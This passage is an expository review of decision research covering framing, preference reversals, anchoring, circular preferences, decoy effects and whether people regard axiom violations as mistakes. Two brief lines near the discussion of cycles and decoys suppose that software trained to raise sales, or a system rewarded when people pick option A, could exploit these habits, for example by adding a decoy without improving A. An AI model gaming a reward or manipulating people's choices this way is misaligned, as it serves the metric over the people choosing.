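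A more direct test adds the word "exactly" to the question. Mandel had also done this, with about 38 people in each condition, and the gap between the versions fell from 32 percentage points to 16, a drop small enough to be chance. Simmons and Nelson (2013) repeated the test in *Exactly* with about 98 people per condition and still found a strong framing effect. They also report results from their colleague Uri Simonsohn, who runs the experiment in class with "exactly" in the wording. Over two years and 250 students, 63% chose to save exactly 200 people, but only 25% chose to let exactly 400 die.

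Even with the word "exactly", the descriptions are lopsided, since the certain program mentions only the survivors or only the dead, while the gamble covers everyone. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, tested 1,697 American adults on four scenarios in which people, crops, money or animals were at risk. With the usual wording, people took the gamble 23.8% of the time in the gain version and 47.5% in the loss version. With both options described in full, the figures were 25.0% and 34.9%. Completing the descriptions thus removed more than half of the gap, but about 10 points remained. Earlier studies with complete descriptions had usually found no gap, but most had fewer than 100 participants for that comparison and could easily have missed one this small.

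DeKay could also make the effect much larger, or reverse it, by choosing which half of each option to mention. Only 11.3% took the gamble when the gain version set "200 saved" against "a 2/3 chance that none are saved", but 82.3% did when the loss version set "400 die" against "a 1/3 chance that none die". When each option mentioned its other half instead, the effect reversed, with 62.0% gambling in the gain version and 20.7% in the loss version. Prospect theory doesn't specify how people treat a phrase like "400 people will not be saved", or what they assume about the half they aren't told. A simpler rule predicts most of the pattern. Each description scores +1 if it mentions only the good side, −1 if it mentions only the bad side and 0 if it mentions both, and people are expected to lean toward the option with the higher score. To explain the remaining 10 points, DeKay had to assume that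 "400 will not be saved" strikes people as less bad than "none will be saved".

Mandel's reply therefore succeeds in part. Some people who look inconsistent are answering a different question from the one the experimenter meant to ask, and a modeler who described the options as those people understood them could fit a utility function to their choices. But other framing effects are much harder to explain this way. Tversky and Kahneman described a game with a 75% chance of ending at once with no prize. Players who survived that stage would get either a sure $30 or an 80% chance of $45, and had to choose before the game began. Of 85 people, 74% chose the $30. Another 81 people chose between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45, which are the same overall odds as in the two-stage game, and only 42% chose the $30. One participant in ten played for real money. A different reading of "$30"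 seems unlikely to explain the difference. People seem to ignore the opening stage and treat the $30 as certain.

### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

Changing the kind of answer that people give can have the same effect as changing the words. In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered students pairs of gambles such as these:

- a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
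- a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

In a 1971 experiment by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, students chose between pairs of gambles. In one pair, the safer gamble offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the riskier one offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The average payoffs are almost identical, at $3.95 and $3.94. Students often chose the safer gamble but set a higher minimum selling price for the riskier one, a pattern psychologists call preference reversal. Of 173 students, 127 did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safer gamble. Carelessness can't explain the result, because the opposite pattern was rare.

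Preference reversals are a problem for anyone who wants to measure utility. If each gamble has one utility and more money is better, a person should set a higher price on the gamble they would choose. Choices and prices are both standard ways of finding out what people want, but here they produce opposite rankings.

In a 1990 study by Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman, about two-thirds of the reversals came from overpricing the long shot, and only about a tenth came from intransitive preferences, which run in a circle. The study separated these causes by adding a sure payment to the comparison. Suppose someone chooses the safer gamble but prices it at $3.50 and the long shot at $5, and is then offered $4 in place of each. If they prefer $4 to the long shot, they overpriced the long shot. If they prefer the long shot to $4, $4 to the safer gamble, and the safer gamble to the long shot,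 their preferences are intransitive. When asked for a price in dollars, people seem to focus on the $16 prize and then fail to mark it down enough for the poor odds. Tversky and Kahneman had already warned in 1981 that this kind of anchoring made prices a biased measure of how people rank gambles.

Slovic argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often have no stored ranking to consult, so they construct a preference while answering, from whatever considerations the question brings to mind. Different questions therefore produce different preferences. If Slovic is right, it may be a mistake to ask which answer reveals a person's true utility, because that utility may not have existed before the question was asked.

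People seem to construct only some of their preferences from the description, usually when they have to trade one good thing against another. They seem to bring firm views to other comparisons. Everyone in the disease problem wanted fewer deaths, and all 86 students took the extra $10 once they could see it.

### Arbitrary anchors and orderly prices

Constructed preferences can look consistent. *Coherent Arbitrariness*, a 2003 paper by Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec, reports an experiment in which 55 business students were shown six products, including a cordless keyboard, a trackball and two bottles of wine. Each student turned the last two digits of their social security number into a price, said whether they would pay that price for each product, and then stated the most they would pay. Although the digits had nothing to do with the products, students with digits in the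 top fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. For the trackball, the averages were $26 and $9.

Each student's prices still made sense relative to one another. More than 95% of the students offered more for the keyboard than for the trackball, and more for the fine wine than for the ordinary one. The same happened with unpleasant noises, which have no shop price. One group first considered whether they would listen again for 10 cents, and another considered 50 cents. Both groups then named the payment they would need for noises of different lengths. The 50-cent group wanted more money, but both groups wanted more for a longer noise.

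This limits what a consistency test can establish. A student who would pay up to $16 for the keyboard and $9 for the trackball is consistent, and so is one who would pay up to $56 and $26. Shopping with those limits, both could earn a perfect cost-efficiency index. A utility function fitted to either student would also predict that student's next purchase well, as long as the anchor's effect lasted. But an assistant told to buy whatever its user values above the price would buy a $40 keyboard for the second student and not the first, because the two have different government-issued numbers.

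The size of the effect is uncertain. Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the noise experiment in 2014 and found a much smaller difference, which could have been due to chance. Anchors do, however, change people's guesses about facts. Klein and colleagues gave people a number that was too high or too low before asking them for Chicago's population, the height of Everest and two other quantities, and the anchor had a significant effect on all four questions in all 36 samples. Anchors plausibly affect prices less, because people may know almost nothing about Chicago's population but can draw on what they have paid before when they price a familiar product.

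### What makes the effects larger or smaller

DeKay's results show that the exact wording makes the most difference. The subject and the numbers matter less. Kühberger describes a large study that varied whether lives, money, animals or crops were at stake, how much was at stake, the odds and how the problem expressed them. It found an average gap of about 26 points, which persisted across nearly all these changes. The later version of prospect theory predicts that the effect reverses at low odds, since people overweight small probabilities, but a meta-analysis by Kühberger and colleagues found no such reversal. Giving the outcomes as percentages instead of numbers of lives can also change people's attitude to risk, according to *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*.

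Framing effects tend to grow under time pressure and shrink when people are made to deliberate. Rachev and colleagues found slightly larger effects among people who felt more stressed or more worried about the coronavirus, and smaller ones among people who recognized the problem. Expertise doesn't always prevent framing effects, since Tversky and Kahneman saw the reversal among physicians and university faculty. Kühberger finds no consistent link between framing effects and thinking style, and only small effects of age and skill with numbers.

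Real money does not remove the inconsistencies. When Tversky and Kahneman divided the sums in the paired decisions by 50 and let one participant in ten play for real money, 60% still chose the inferior combination. Preference reversal also persisted with real payoffs, including in an experiment by David Grether and Charles Plott (1979).

Experience seems to reduce framing effects and preference reversals more than payment does. People rate the same ground beef more highly when it is labeled "80% lean" than "20% fat", but Kühberger cites evidence that effects of this kind weaken or disappear once people have tried the product. James Cox and Grether found in 1996 that preference reversals faded when people priced the same gambles repeatedly in an auction. A utility function may therefore work better as an approximation for things people buy and use often than for a choice they face once on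 a questionnaire.

Framing also affects behavior outside experiments less than the disease problem might suggest. Kühberger reports that describing health advice in terms of gains or losses barely changes how persuasive it is, with effects of around 0.10, compared with 0.60 for the disease problem on the same scale. Rachev and colleagues found that people who said they were doing everything they could to slow the coronavirus were as susceptible to the wording of the disease problem as people who were doing less.

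## Choices that depend on which options are compared

In a utility model, tea has the same score whether the alternative is coffee or water. People often compare options one feature at a time instead of scoring each one, noticing that one is cheaper and another is closer. Comparing this way can lead someone to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. It can also mean that adding an option nobody wants changes which of the others people choose.

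### Tversky's five gambles

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, set out to produce circular preferences with five gambles, each of which paid either a prize or nothing.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| B | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| C | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| D | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| E | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

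Each gamble's card gave the prize in figures but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. People could easily see that one prize was 25 cents larger but miss a difference of 1/24 between two discs. Tversky expected some people to ignore that difference and choose the larger prize when they compared neighbors in the table. He expected the same people to choose the better chance when they compared A and E, because a difference of 4/24 is hard to overlook.

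Suppose someone chooses the gamble with the better chance of winning, unless the chances differ by less than 3/24, in which case they choose the larger prize. They choose A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E, each time for an extra 25 cents. But they choose E over A, because those chances differ by at least 3/24. A utility function that fits the first four choices has to score A highest and E lowest, so no function fits all five. Psychologists call this rule a lexicographic semiorder. It can be sensible, as in Tversky's example of an employer who cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are unreliable, and so picks the more experienced of two applicants whose scores are within three points of each other.

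Tversky first screened 18 Harvard undergraduates on the four neighboring pairs and on A against E. Eight of them mostly took the larger prize between neighbors but preferred E to A. Those eight returned for five weekly sessions and chose between the gambles in each possible pair 20 times. One student chose A over B 75% of the time, B over C 85%, C over D 80% and D over E 85%, but chose A over E only 15% of the time. Six of the eight had cycles in their majority choices, and almost all the cycles were where the rule predicted. By Tversky's statistical test, five of the six had cycles too strong to be chance.

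The spacing of the gambles affected how many students passed the screening test. Among 36 other students, 13 passed with these gambles, six passed when Tversky doubled the gaps between the chances, and eight passed when he cut the gaps between the prizes to about 10 cents. Earlier researchers had found no convincing cycles, but they had not designed their options to produce them.

### Changing preferences that look circular

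Tversky counted a student as preferring A to B if the student chose A more than half the time. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, object that such majorities can form a cycle even when the person never has a circular preference. In their example, a student meets an adviser every Monday, Wednesday and Friday, and each time offers the adviser a choice of two places. Over many weeks, the adviser picks the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, each two-thirds of the time.

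The adviser picks whichever place is closer to that day's classroom. On Mondays the order from nearest to farthest is alumni center, library, coffee shop. On Wednesdays it is library, coffee shop, alumni center, and on Fridays it is coffee shop, alumni center, library. Each day's ranking is transitive, and the cycle appears only when the student combines the choices from different days.

Regenwetter and colleagues therefore use a different test. If a person always chooses from *some* transitive ranking, even one that keeps changing, then any three options must satisfy the triangle inequality:

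P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

To see why, suppose someone ranks A above B 90% of the time and B above C 90% of the time. Both rankings must hold at once at least 80% of the time, and A is then also above C, so the person must choose A over C at least 80% of the time. Someone who chose A over C only 70% of the time would have a total of 1.1 and fail the test, even though their majority choices contain no cycle. The adviser passes, with a total of exactly 1.

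The Harvard student described above chose A over D 45% of the time, D over E 85% and A over E 15%, which gives 0.45 + 0.85 − 0.15 = 1.15. But the student made only 20 choices per pair, and Regenwetter and colleagues calculate that violations this large could easily arise by chance (p = .34). Only one of Tversky's eight students broke the inequalities by a statistically significant margin. Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, using Tversky's gambles with prizes raised for inflation, a second set with equal average payouts and a third with prizes such as coffees and movie rentals. One student failed the test on both sets of cash gambles and nobody else failed, so there were two failures in 54 tests, no more than chance would produce.

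Passing the test doesn't prove that someone's preferences are transitive. A person with truly circular preferences who followed them only two-thirds of the time would produce the same figures as the adviser. Regenwetter and colleagues acknowledge that a model with intransitive preferences might also fit their data.

In *Violations of transitive preference* (2024), Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues fitted models of this kind to data from Tversky's experiment and four replications, including Regenwetter and colleagues'. In their main model, people weigh the difference in the chance of winning against the difference in the prize. The experimenters recruited 116 people across the five experiments and screened out 26 before the main sessions. For 26 of the remaining 90, the best-supported model had cyclical majorities and broke the triangle inequality. None of these 26 took part in Regenwetter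 and colleagues' replication.

The two teams can reach different conclusions about the same person. Ranyard and colleagues found that the Harvard student's choices were about ten times as probable under a model with no restrictions as under one that imposes the triangle inequality. A significance test shows only that such choices could have occurred under the inequality, whereas this comparison also measures how well the alternative explains them. A minority of people probably do have circular preferences between gambles designed to produce them.

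Even if Regenwetter and colleagues are right, a model with one fixed utility per option can predict badly. In the Bradley–Terry model, the option with the higher utility is chosen more than half the time, so majority choices can never form a cycle. Fitted to the adviser's choices, the model would give all three places the same utility and forecast even odds for every pair, even though anyone who knew the adviser's timetable could predict every choice.

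### Regret theory and the search for true cycles

Tversky also described a more general way of comparing options. A person takes the difference between two options on each feature, converts it into an advantage or disadvantage, and adds these up. Tversky proved that with three or more features, preferences formed this way are guaranteed to be transitive only if each advantage is proportional to the difference. If large differences count disproportionately more than small ones, preferences among some options will form a cycle.

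Birnbaum and Schmidt (2010) classify regret theory, which the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published in 1982, as a model of this type. In regret theory, people compare what two gambles would pay in each possible state of the world, rather than comparing the gambles' features. They expect to regret a choice if the other gamble would have paid more, and this regret grows disproportionately with the difference in payoff. Suppose an urn holds one red, one green and one blue ball, and three gambles pay according to which ball is drawn.

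| Gamble | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | £10 | £20 | £30 |
| G | £20 | £30 | £10 |
| H | £30 | £10 | £20 |

Suppose regret equals the square of the amount missed. Someone who picks F over G misses £10 if the ball is red and £10 if it is green, for a regret of 100 + 100 = 200. Someone who picks G over F misses £20 if the ball is blue, for a regret of 400, so F is the better choice. By the same arithmetic, G is better than H, and H is better than F. Under expected utility theory, all three are equally good, whatever the shape of the utility curve, because each gives the same chances of the same prizes.

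In 1991, Loomes, Chris Starmer and Sugden reported that cycles in the direction predicted by regret theory were more common than cycles in the opposite direction. Regenwetter and colleagues doubt that counting cycles is informative, because a person who ranked 102 items consistently except for preferring the worst to the best would produce 100 cycles. They reanalyzed 107 sets of choices pooled across people, including data from the 1991 study, and found that only four significantly violated the triangle inequalities.

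Pooling people's choices can hide real cycles as well as create false ones. Suppose 10% of people always chose A over B, B over C, and C over A, while everyone else split evenly on each pair. Each option would then beat the next with 55% of the vote. The total in the triangle inequality would be 0.55 + 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.65, well below the limit of 1, so the test would not detect the 10% whose choices are cyclic.

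Studies of individuals have mostly found few cycles. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, re-examined Tversky's question because his analysis had not allowed each participant to have a different true ranking. Birnbaum (2010) ran four studies of the priority heuristic, a popular variant of Tversky's rule, and very few people showed the cycles it predicts. *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (2025) had 76 people compare ways of dividing a budget, and 69 of them showed no cycles within any group of options. Changes of ranking were far more common, and only 26 people kept the same order across three transformed versions of the options.

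Purchases show much the same pattern. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) reports that transitivity accounted for an average of only 7.7% of the contradictions in households' purchases. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) explains that budget experiments with three assets can also separate failures of transitivity from more basic failures. In Dembo and colleagues' experiment, no student's violations were failures of transitivity alone. Assuming transitivity is therefore usually a small error compared with the other errors in a utility model.

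### What a cycle costs

The money pump would work on someone with the preferences regret theory describes. They would pay a penny to swap G for F, another to swap F for H, and a third to get G back. Birnbaum and Schmidt report that most theorists consider circular preferences irrational, though a few, such as Peter Fishburn, do not.

Tversky doubted that his students were being irrational. Comparing gambles feature by feature saves effort and usually gives good answers. It goes wrong mainly when someone has designed the options to exploit it. Most decisions also offer little opportunity for a money pump. Someone who turns down one job for a second, and the second for a third, seldom gets to reconsider the first. People can also stop trading once they notice that the trades are going in a circle.

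An observer can also find it hard to tell whether a money pump is operating. Suppose the adviser has booked the coffee shop, then pays on Monday to move to the alumni center, on Wednesday to move to the library, and on Friday to move back to the coffee shop. The adviser has paid three times and ended up with the original booking, but each payment bought a shorter walk. The observer can call this a loss only by assuming that the coffee shop on Friday is the same option as the coffee shop on Monday.

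A cycle can be costly even without endless trades. A student who started with gamble E and followed the neighboring choices up the table would lose 6 to 12 cents of average payout at each step and end up with A, which is worth 37 cents less than E. Tversky describes a car buyer in the same position, who intends to get the basic model for $2,089 but accepts power steering, a radio, power brakes and other extras because each adds so little to the price. The final bill is $2,593, and the buyer would rather have the basic car than pay $504 for all the extras. The salesman only had to choose the order of the offers. This weakens Tversky's defense, because sellers do design choices to exploit such habits, and software that learns to increase sales could do so too.

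### Decoys and regularity

Adding a third option can change how people choose between two others, even when their choices don't form a cycle. In *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) asked 153 business students to choose between products described by two numbers. For example, one beer cost $1.80 for a six-pack and had a quality rating of 50 out of 100, while another cost $2.60 and had a rating of 70. Some students also saw a third beer that cost $1.80 and had a rating of 40. This decoy is worse than the first beer, which has a higher rating at the same price, but not clearly worse than the second, which costs more.

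Hardly anyone chose the decoys, but adding a decoy made the similar, better product more popular. Across six kinds of product, the better product's share rose in 18 of 24 comparisons, by an average of 9.2 percentage points. Psychologists call this the attraction effect. It was weaker when the same students chose twice, two weeks apart. Then 56% chose the better product with the decoy present, and 53% chose it without the decoy. Huber and colleagues suspected that many students had just repeated their earlier answers.

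The effect violates a condition called regularity, which states that adding an option to a menu cannot make a person more likely to pick one already there. Suppose 40% of shoppers choose A and 60% choose B, but after the shop adds a decoy, 50% choose A, 48% choose B and 2% choose the decoy. In a random utility model, each option's utility includes some random noise, and a shopper picks A from the larger menu only if A's utility is higher than both B's and the decoy's. Anyone who picks A from the three options would therefore also have picked it when B was the only alternative, so A's share cannot rise above 40%, whatever the size or shape of the noise.

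Regularity is a much weaker requirement than the Boltzmann formula's, which is that the ratio between A's share and B's never changes. Economists have long known that this stricter condition can fail. If half of a town's commuters take a taxi and half take a blue bus, adding an identical red bus should only split the bus riders, but the formula predicts that a third of commuters will choose each vehicle. A random utility model can avoid this mistake if the random bumps for the two buses move together, but correlated bumps can't account for the effect of decoys. *A Conditional Probability Hierarchy for Stochastic Choice* (2026), which sorts models by the choice patterns they allow, therefore puts the attraction effect one level beyond the bus problem.

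Theorists can still predict the effect if they stop scoring each option separately. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) models choices as depending on how the options rank on each attribute. Suppose the decoy costs slightly more than the cheap beer but less than the good one. Adding it moves the good beer from second to third on price, while the cheap beer is no longer last on quality. In *Associative Networks in Decision Making* (2026), a decoy instead supplies information that favors the option that beats it. That would also explain why decoys can work when people can see them but cannot choose them.

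### Where decoys stop working

The attraction effect became famous partly through classroom results. The psychologist Dan Ariely described one in a bestselling book, in which a decoy raised the share of people choosing an option from 32% to 84%. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) could not replicate that result or several others. They ran 38 studies in all and found that the effect depended heavily on whether people saw the options' attributes as numbers.

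One of their experiments offered a choice between a 73% chance of $12 and a 28% chance of $33, with a 28% chance of $30 as the decoy. When participants read the probabilities as numbers, the decoy raised the share choosing the $33 gamble from 21% to 37%. When they saw the probabilities as shaded parts of a wheel, the share went from 34% to 35%. The decoy effect was significant in four of the five studies that described everything in numbers, and in two of the five that added pictures or words to the numbers. It was not significant in any of the 27 studies in which people could see, taste or otherwise judge at least one feature for themselves.

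In some of those studies, the decoy seemed to hurt the product it resembled. Adding diluted grape Kool-Aid to a choice between normal grape and normal cherry reduced grape's share from 53% to 39%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Adding an unpleasantly named brand of spring water reduced the ordinary spring water's share from 70% to 52%, which was significant. Frederick and colleagues call this the repulsion effect and suggest that a bad product can taint similar ones. The effect also violates regularity if the rival product gains share, as cherry did. The evidence for it is weaker, though. A photo of a poor television picture appeared to have this effect in one study, but not when they repeated the study with 4,033 web users.

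Simonson's 2014 reply, *Vices and virtues of misguided replications*, argues that these failures are unsurprising, because a decoy can work only if people notice that another option beats it and don't already have stronger reasons for choosing. This is a fair criticism of some of the studies. In one about hotel rooms, 13% of people chose the supposedly inferior room, so many of them may not have seen it as inferior. But the argument doesn't explain the gambles, where only one of 204 people who saw the wheels chose the decoy and the effect still disappeared.

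Later work broadly supports both the attraction effect and the doubts about how widely it applies. *Factors that promote the repulsion effect in preferential choice* describes the effect as fairly robust but dependent on the task. It appears often when options are presented as numbers, is usually weaker with pictures, and sometimes reverses. *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli* (2023) notes that the effect once seemed large and easy to apply, but that its scope is now disputed. A preregistered test in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) again found a significant attraction effect in people's choices between products (p = .01).

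Outside the laboratory, decoys probably matter little to a shopper who can taste the drink or look at the television. But Simonson maintains that the effect often occurs in real markets, especially where price is one of the features, and *Pairwise Attribute Normalization* (Landry and Webb, 2019) cites field studies from 1999 and 2010 that found such effects. Decoys have worked best when people see little except numbers, as they do when comparing insurance policies or phone contracts online.

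In those conditions, a utility function fitted to choices between two options will mispredict what people choose when a third is added. It is also unclear what the choices reveal about people's values. In the invented example, 40% of shoppers choose A from one menu and 50% from the other, and there is no particular reason to think the smaller menu better reflects what they value. A system rewarded whenever someone chooses A could easily raise its score by adding a decoy, without making A any better.

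## Whether people regard their inconsistent choices as mistakes

When someone's choices conflict, an observer usually can't tell which of them reflects what the person values, but the person may be able to. Since the 1950s, researchers have shown people their own conflicting choices and asked whether they want to change any. If people regard the conflict as a mistake, a utility function could still describe what they want, even though it fails to describe what they do. If they understand the conflict and still want to keep both choices, a utility function doesn't describe what they want either.

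### The Allais gambles

The debate began with two choices that the French economist Maurice Allais devised in 1952. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, gives the prizes in millions of francs:

- 100 for certain, or a gamble with a 10% chance of 500, an 89% chance of 100 and a 1% chance of nothing
- an 11% chance of 100, or a 10% chance of 500

Allais held that very prudent people take the certain 100 in the first choice and the 10% chance of 500 in the second. Under expected utility theory, these choices require

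u(100) > 0.10·u(500) + 0.89·u(100) + 0.01·u(0)

0.89·u(0) + 0.11·u(100) < 0.90·u(0) + 0.10·u(500)

Subtracting 0.89·u(100) from both sides of the first line, and 0.89·u(0) from both sides of the second, leaves

0.11·u(100) > 0.10·u(500) + 0.01·u(0)

0.11·u(100) < 0.10·u(500) + 0.01·u(0)

No utility function satisfies both lines, however cautious or daring the person is.

These choices violate the independence axiom, under which people should ignore what two gambles have in common when choosing between them. The common part is easier to see if a draw from 100 numbered tickets decides every prize.

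| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, certain prize | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| First choice, gamble | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| Second choice, 11% chance of 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Second choice, 10% chance of 500 | 0 | 500 | 0 |

Within each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option the person takes. Tickets 1 to 11 offer the same alternatives in both choices. Someone who ignores tickets 12 to 100 must therefore take the safer option both times or the riskier option both times.

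The usual defense of Allais's pattern is that drawing ticket 1 feels different in the two choices. In the first, a person who draws it has given up a certain fortune, while in the second they would probably have won nothing anyway. Economists have mostly used the gambles as evidence that expected utility theory describes people badly, but Mongin shows that Allais was making a claim about the "rational man", not the "real man". Allais thought that sensible people who understood probability could rightly choose this way.

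Leonard Savage, who was then developing his own expected utility theory, disagreed, although he first made the choices that Allais predicted when faced with gambles of this kind. After laying out the prizes by ticket, as in the table, he kept the certain prize in the first choice but switched to the safer option in the second. He said of the switch, "I have corrected an error" (quoted in Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022, *When Choices Are Mistakes*). Savage granted that preferences, being subjective, cannot be wrong in one sense, but thought they could be in a subtler sense.

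In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether other people would react as Savage had. They gave subjects Allais-type choices, showed them arguments against their choices, and let them choose again. Few changed their minds, and violations of independence persisted. The experiment had only 29 subjects and the choices were hypothetical, as Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*. But they report that Humphrey and Kruse repeated it to modern standards in 2024 and 2025, with much the same result.

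### Accepting a rule, then breaking it

Nielsen and Rehbeck wanted to know whether people accept the axioms in general, before they see a particular gamble that might make them want an exception. They count a choice as a mistake if the person would not stand by it after understanding the axiom and what it implies. Their 110 subjects, mostly Ohio State University undergraduates, went through three stages.

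Subjects first decided whether to let various rules choose for them. Pictures explained each rule, using colored circles in place of gambles. If a subject accepted the transitivity rule and later chose A over B and B over C, the rule would give them A instead of C. Subjects who declined the rule would choose between A and C themselves. They knew the prizes would lie between $0 and $30 but not which gambles a rule would apply to, so accepting a rule meant trusting it in general. Six of the rules were axioms. Another six, the "control axioms", reversed them, so the control for transitivity would pick C over A. Anyone who accepted rules just to please the experimenters or save effort should have accepted both kinds.

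Subjects then chose between gambles, which Nielsen and Rehbeck had taken from earlier studies because they tended to produce violations. Finally, subjects saw every conflict between a rule they had accepted and the gambles they had chosen. They could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything alone. Any decision from any stage could determine what they earned.

About 85% of subjects accepted each axiom, while only about 10% accepted each control axiom. But subjects who wanted to follow an axiom were no more likely to do so. They violated the axioms they had accepted 30% of the time and the ones they had rejected 24% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance.

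| Rule | What it requires | Conflicts | Changed the gambles | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Choosing the same way when the same choice comes up again | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Still choosing A after one of the rejected options disappears | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | Choosing A over C after choosing A over B and B over C | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
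| Branch independence | Choosing the same way when a part that both gambles share changes | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | Choosing the same way after mixing both gambles with a third | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Stochastic dominance | Taking the gamble with better chances of winning any given sum or more | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six axioms | | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| All six control axioms | | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

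(In the remaining cases, subjects changed both, or changed their gambles in a way that still broke the rule.)

Subjects were more than three times as likely to change their gambles to fit an axiom as to drop the axiom. They were more likely to drop the control axioms. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by the subjects' own standards, but they caution against extending this to violations in general.

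The conflicts that people left unresolved are harder to interpret. Some subjects were probably tired. In a version of the experiment that charged people $1 for turning a rule down, they left 33% of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity and 65% at the last. Others may not have understood what was wrong. Stochastic dominance was the most popular axiom, accepted by 90% of subjects, yet subjects left about half of the conflicts with it unresolved. Few people would knowingly choose worse chances of winning, so these choices probably don't reflect a considered preference for the worse gamble.

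The evidence that people regard their inconsistent choices as mistakes is weakest for independence, the axiom that Savage and Allais argued about. Nielsen and Rehbeck tested it again online with 500 people. When people's choices between gambles conflicted with the axiom, they changed the choices 31% of the time, and they did so just as often when the conflict was with a reversed version of the axiom. Many of those who changed their choices seem to have been deferring to whatever rule was on the screen. More reflective people did not favor the axiom. Those with above-average scores on a test of cognitive reflection, which rewards questioning one's first answer, dropped the axiom about as often as they changed their choices (30% against 27%). Those with below-average scores changed their choices about twice as often as they dropped the axiom.

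### Only some axioms

An average over six axioms can hide large differences between them. *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reanalyzed the laboratory data one axiom at a time, giving each person equal weight regardless of how many conflicts they had. People were clearly more willing to change their gambles to fit an axiom than to fit its reversed version for transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives. For the other four axioms, the difference was not statistically significant.

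That doesn't show that people meant to violate the other four. So few subjects had accepted the control axioms that some of the comparisons could hardly have detected a difference. The clearest example is consistency, where subjects changed their gambles in 79% of the conflicts, but there were only seven conflicts with the reversed version for comparison. The finding of no difference is more secure for independence, because the larger online sample showed none either.

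Bayle and colleagues then ran a new experiment with 451 Americans, testing only independence of irrelevant alternatives, the axiom people violate when a decoy changes their choice between two other options. The pattern held but was much weaker. People who had accepted and violated the axiom corrected 21% of their violations on average, compared with 7% for the reversed rule. The reversed rule would have overruled participants' own choices whenever it applied, yet 51% accepted it. Many of them can't have understood what they were accepting.

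Bayle and colleagues discuss two possible explanations for the differences between axioms. People may reject independence, which would fit Slovic and Tversky's findings. Or they may not see how it applies, because it involves mixing gambles, whereas transitivity involves only ranking them. The choice of questions could also matter. In two of the transitivity questions, one gamble was so clearly better than the others that any violation was probably a lapse of attention, which is easy to spot and correct. An adviser would want to know which explanation is right, since a client who rejects an axiom needs different help from one who doesn't see how it applies.

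### When most violations look intentional

Herweg and colleagues changed several features of Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They suspected that absurd control axioms had made the real ones look better by contrast, so they left the controls out. They called the rules "choice assistants" and let all subjects revise all their decisions about an axiom together, even those who had not accepted it or had not broken it.

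They also changed the gambles to ones that gave people a possible reason to violate an axiom. In this example, the columns show what each gamble pays in four possible outcomes of a single draw.

| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Gamble 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both gambles have a 20% chance of paying €30, but Gamble 1 has a 42% chance of paying €9 and Gamble 2 only 38%, so Gamble 1 stochastically dominates Gamble 2. In the last column, however, someone who picked Gamble 1 gets nothing and sees that Gamble 2 would have paid €30, so a person who wants to avoid regret might prefer Gamble 2.

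The main results come from 237 subjects in Bonn, each tested on four axioms. At the start, an average of 61% of subjects accepted each axiom, from 83% for stochastic dominance to 40% for branch independence. Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the person ended up accepting the axiom and choosing gambles that fit it. They called it intentional if the person ended up not accepting the axiom and still violating it. About a quarter of all cases were one or the other, and roughly 70% of that quarter were intentional. Most of the other cases involved no violation, and the rest were ambiguous.

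The share was highest for branch independence, at 91%. This result bears directly on the old dispute, because Allais's two choices differ only in what tickets 12 to 100 pay, which is 100 under both gambles in the first choice and nothing under both in the second. Savage corrected a violation of this kind, but hardly any of the subjects in Bonn did.

### Where the disagreement comes from

The new display does not explain the difference. Herweg and colleagues showed another 112 subjects the same gambles in Nielsen and Rehbeck's format, as plain lists of prizes and probabilities. Violations of stochastic dominance vanished, presumably because the better gamble was now obvious. For the other three axioms, between 71% and 87% of the clear violations were still intentional.

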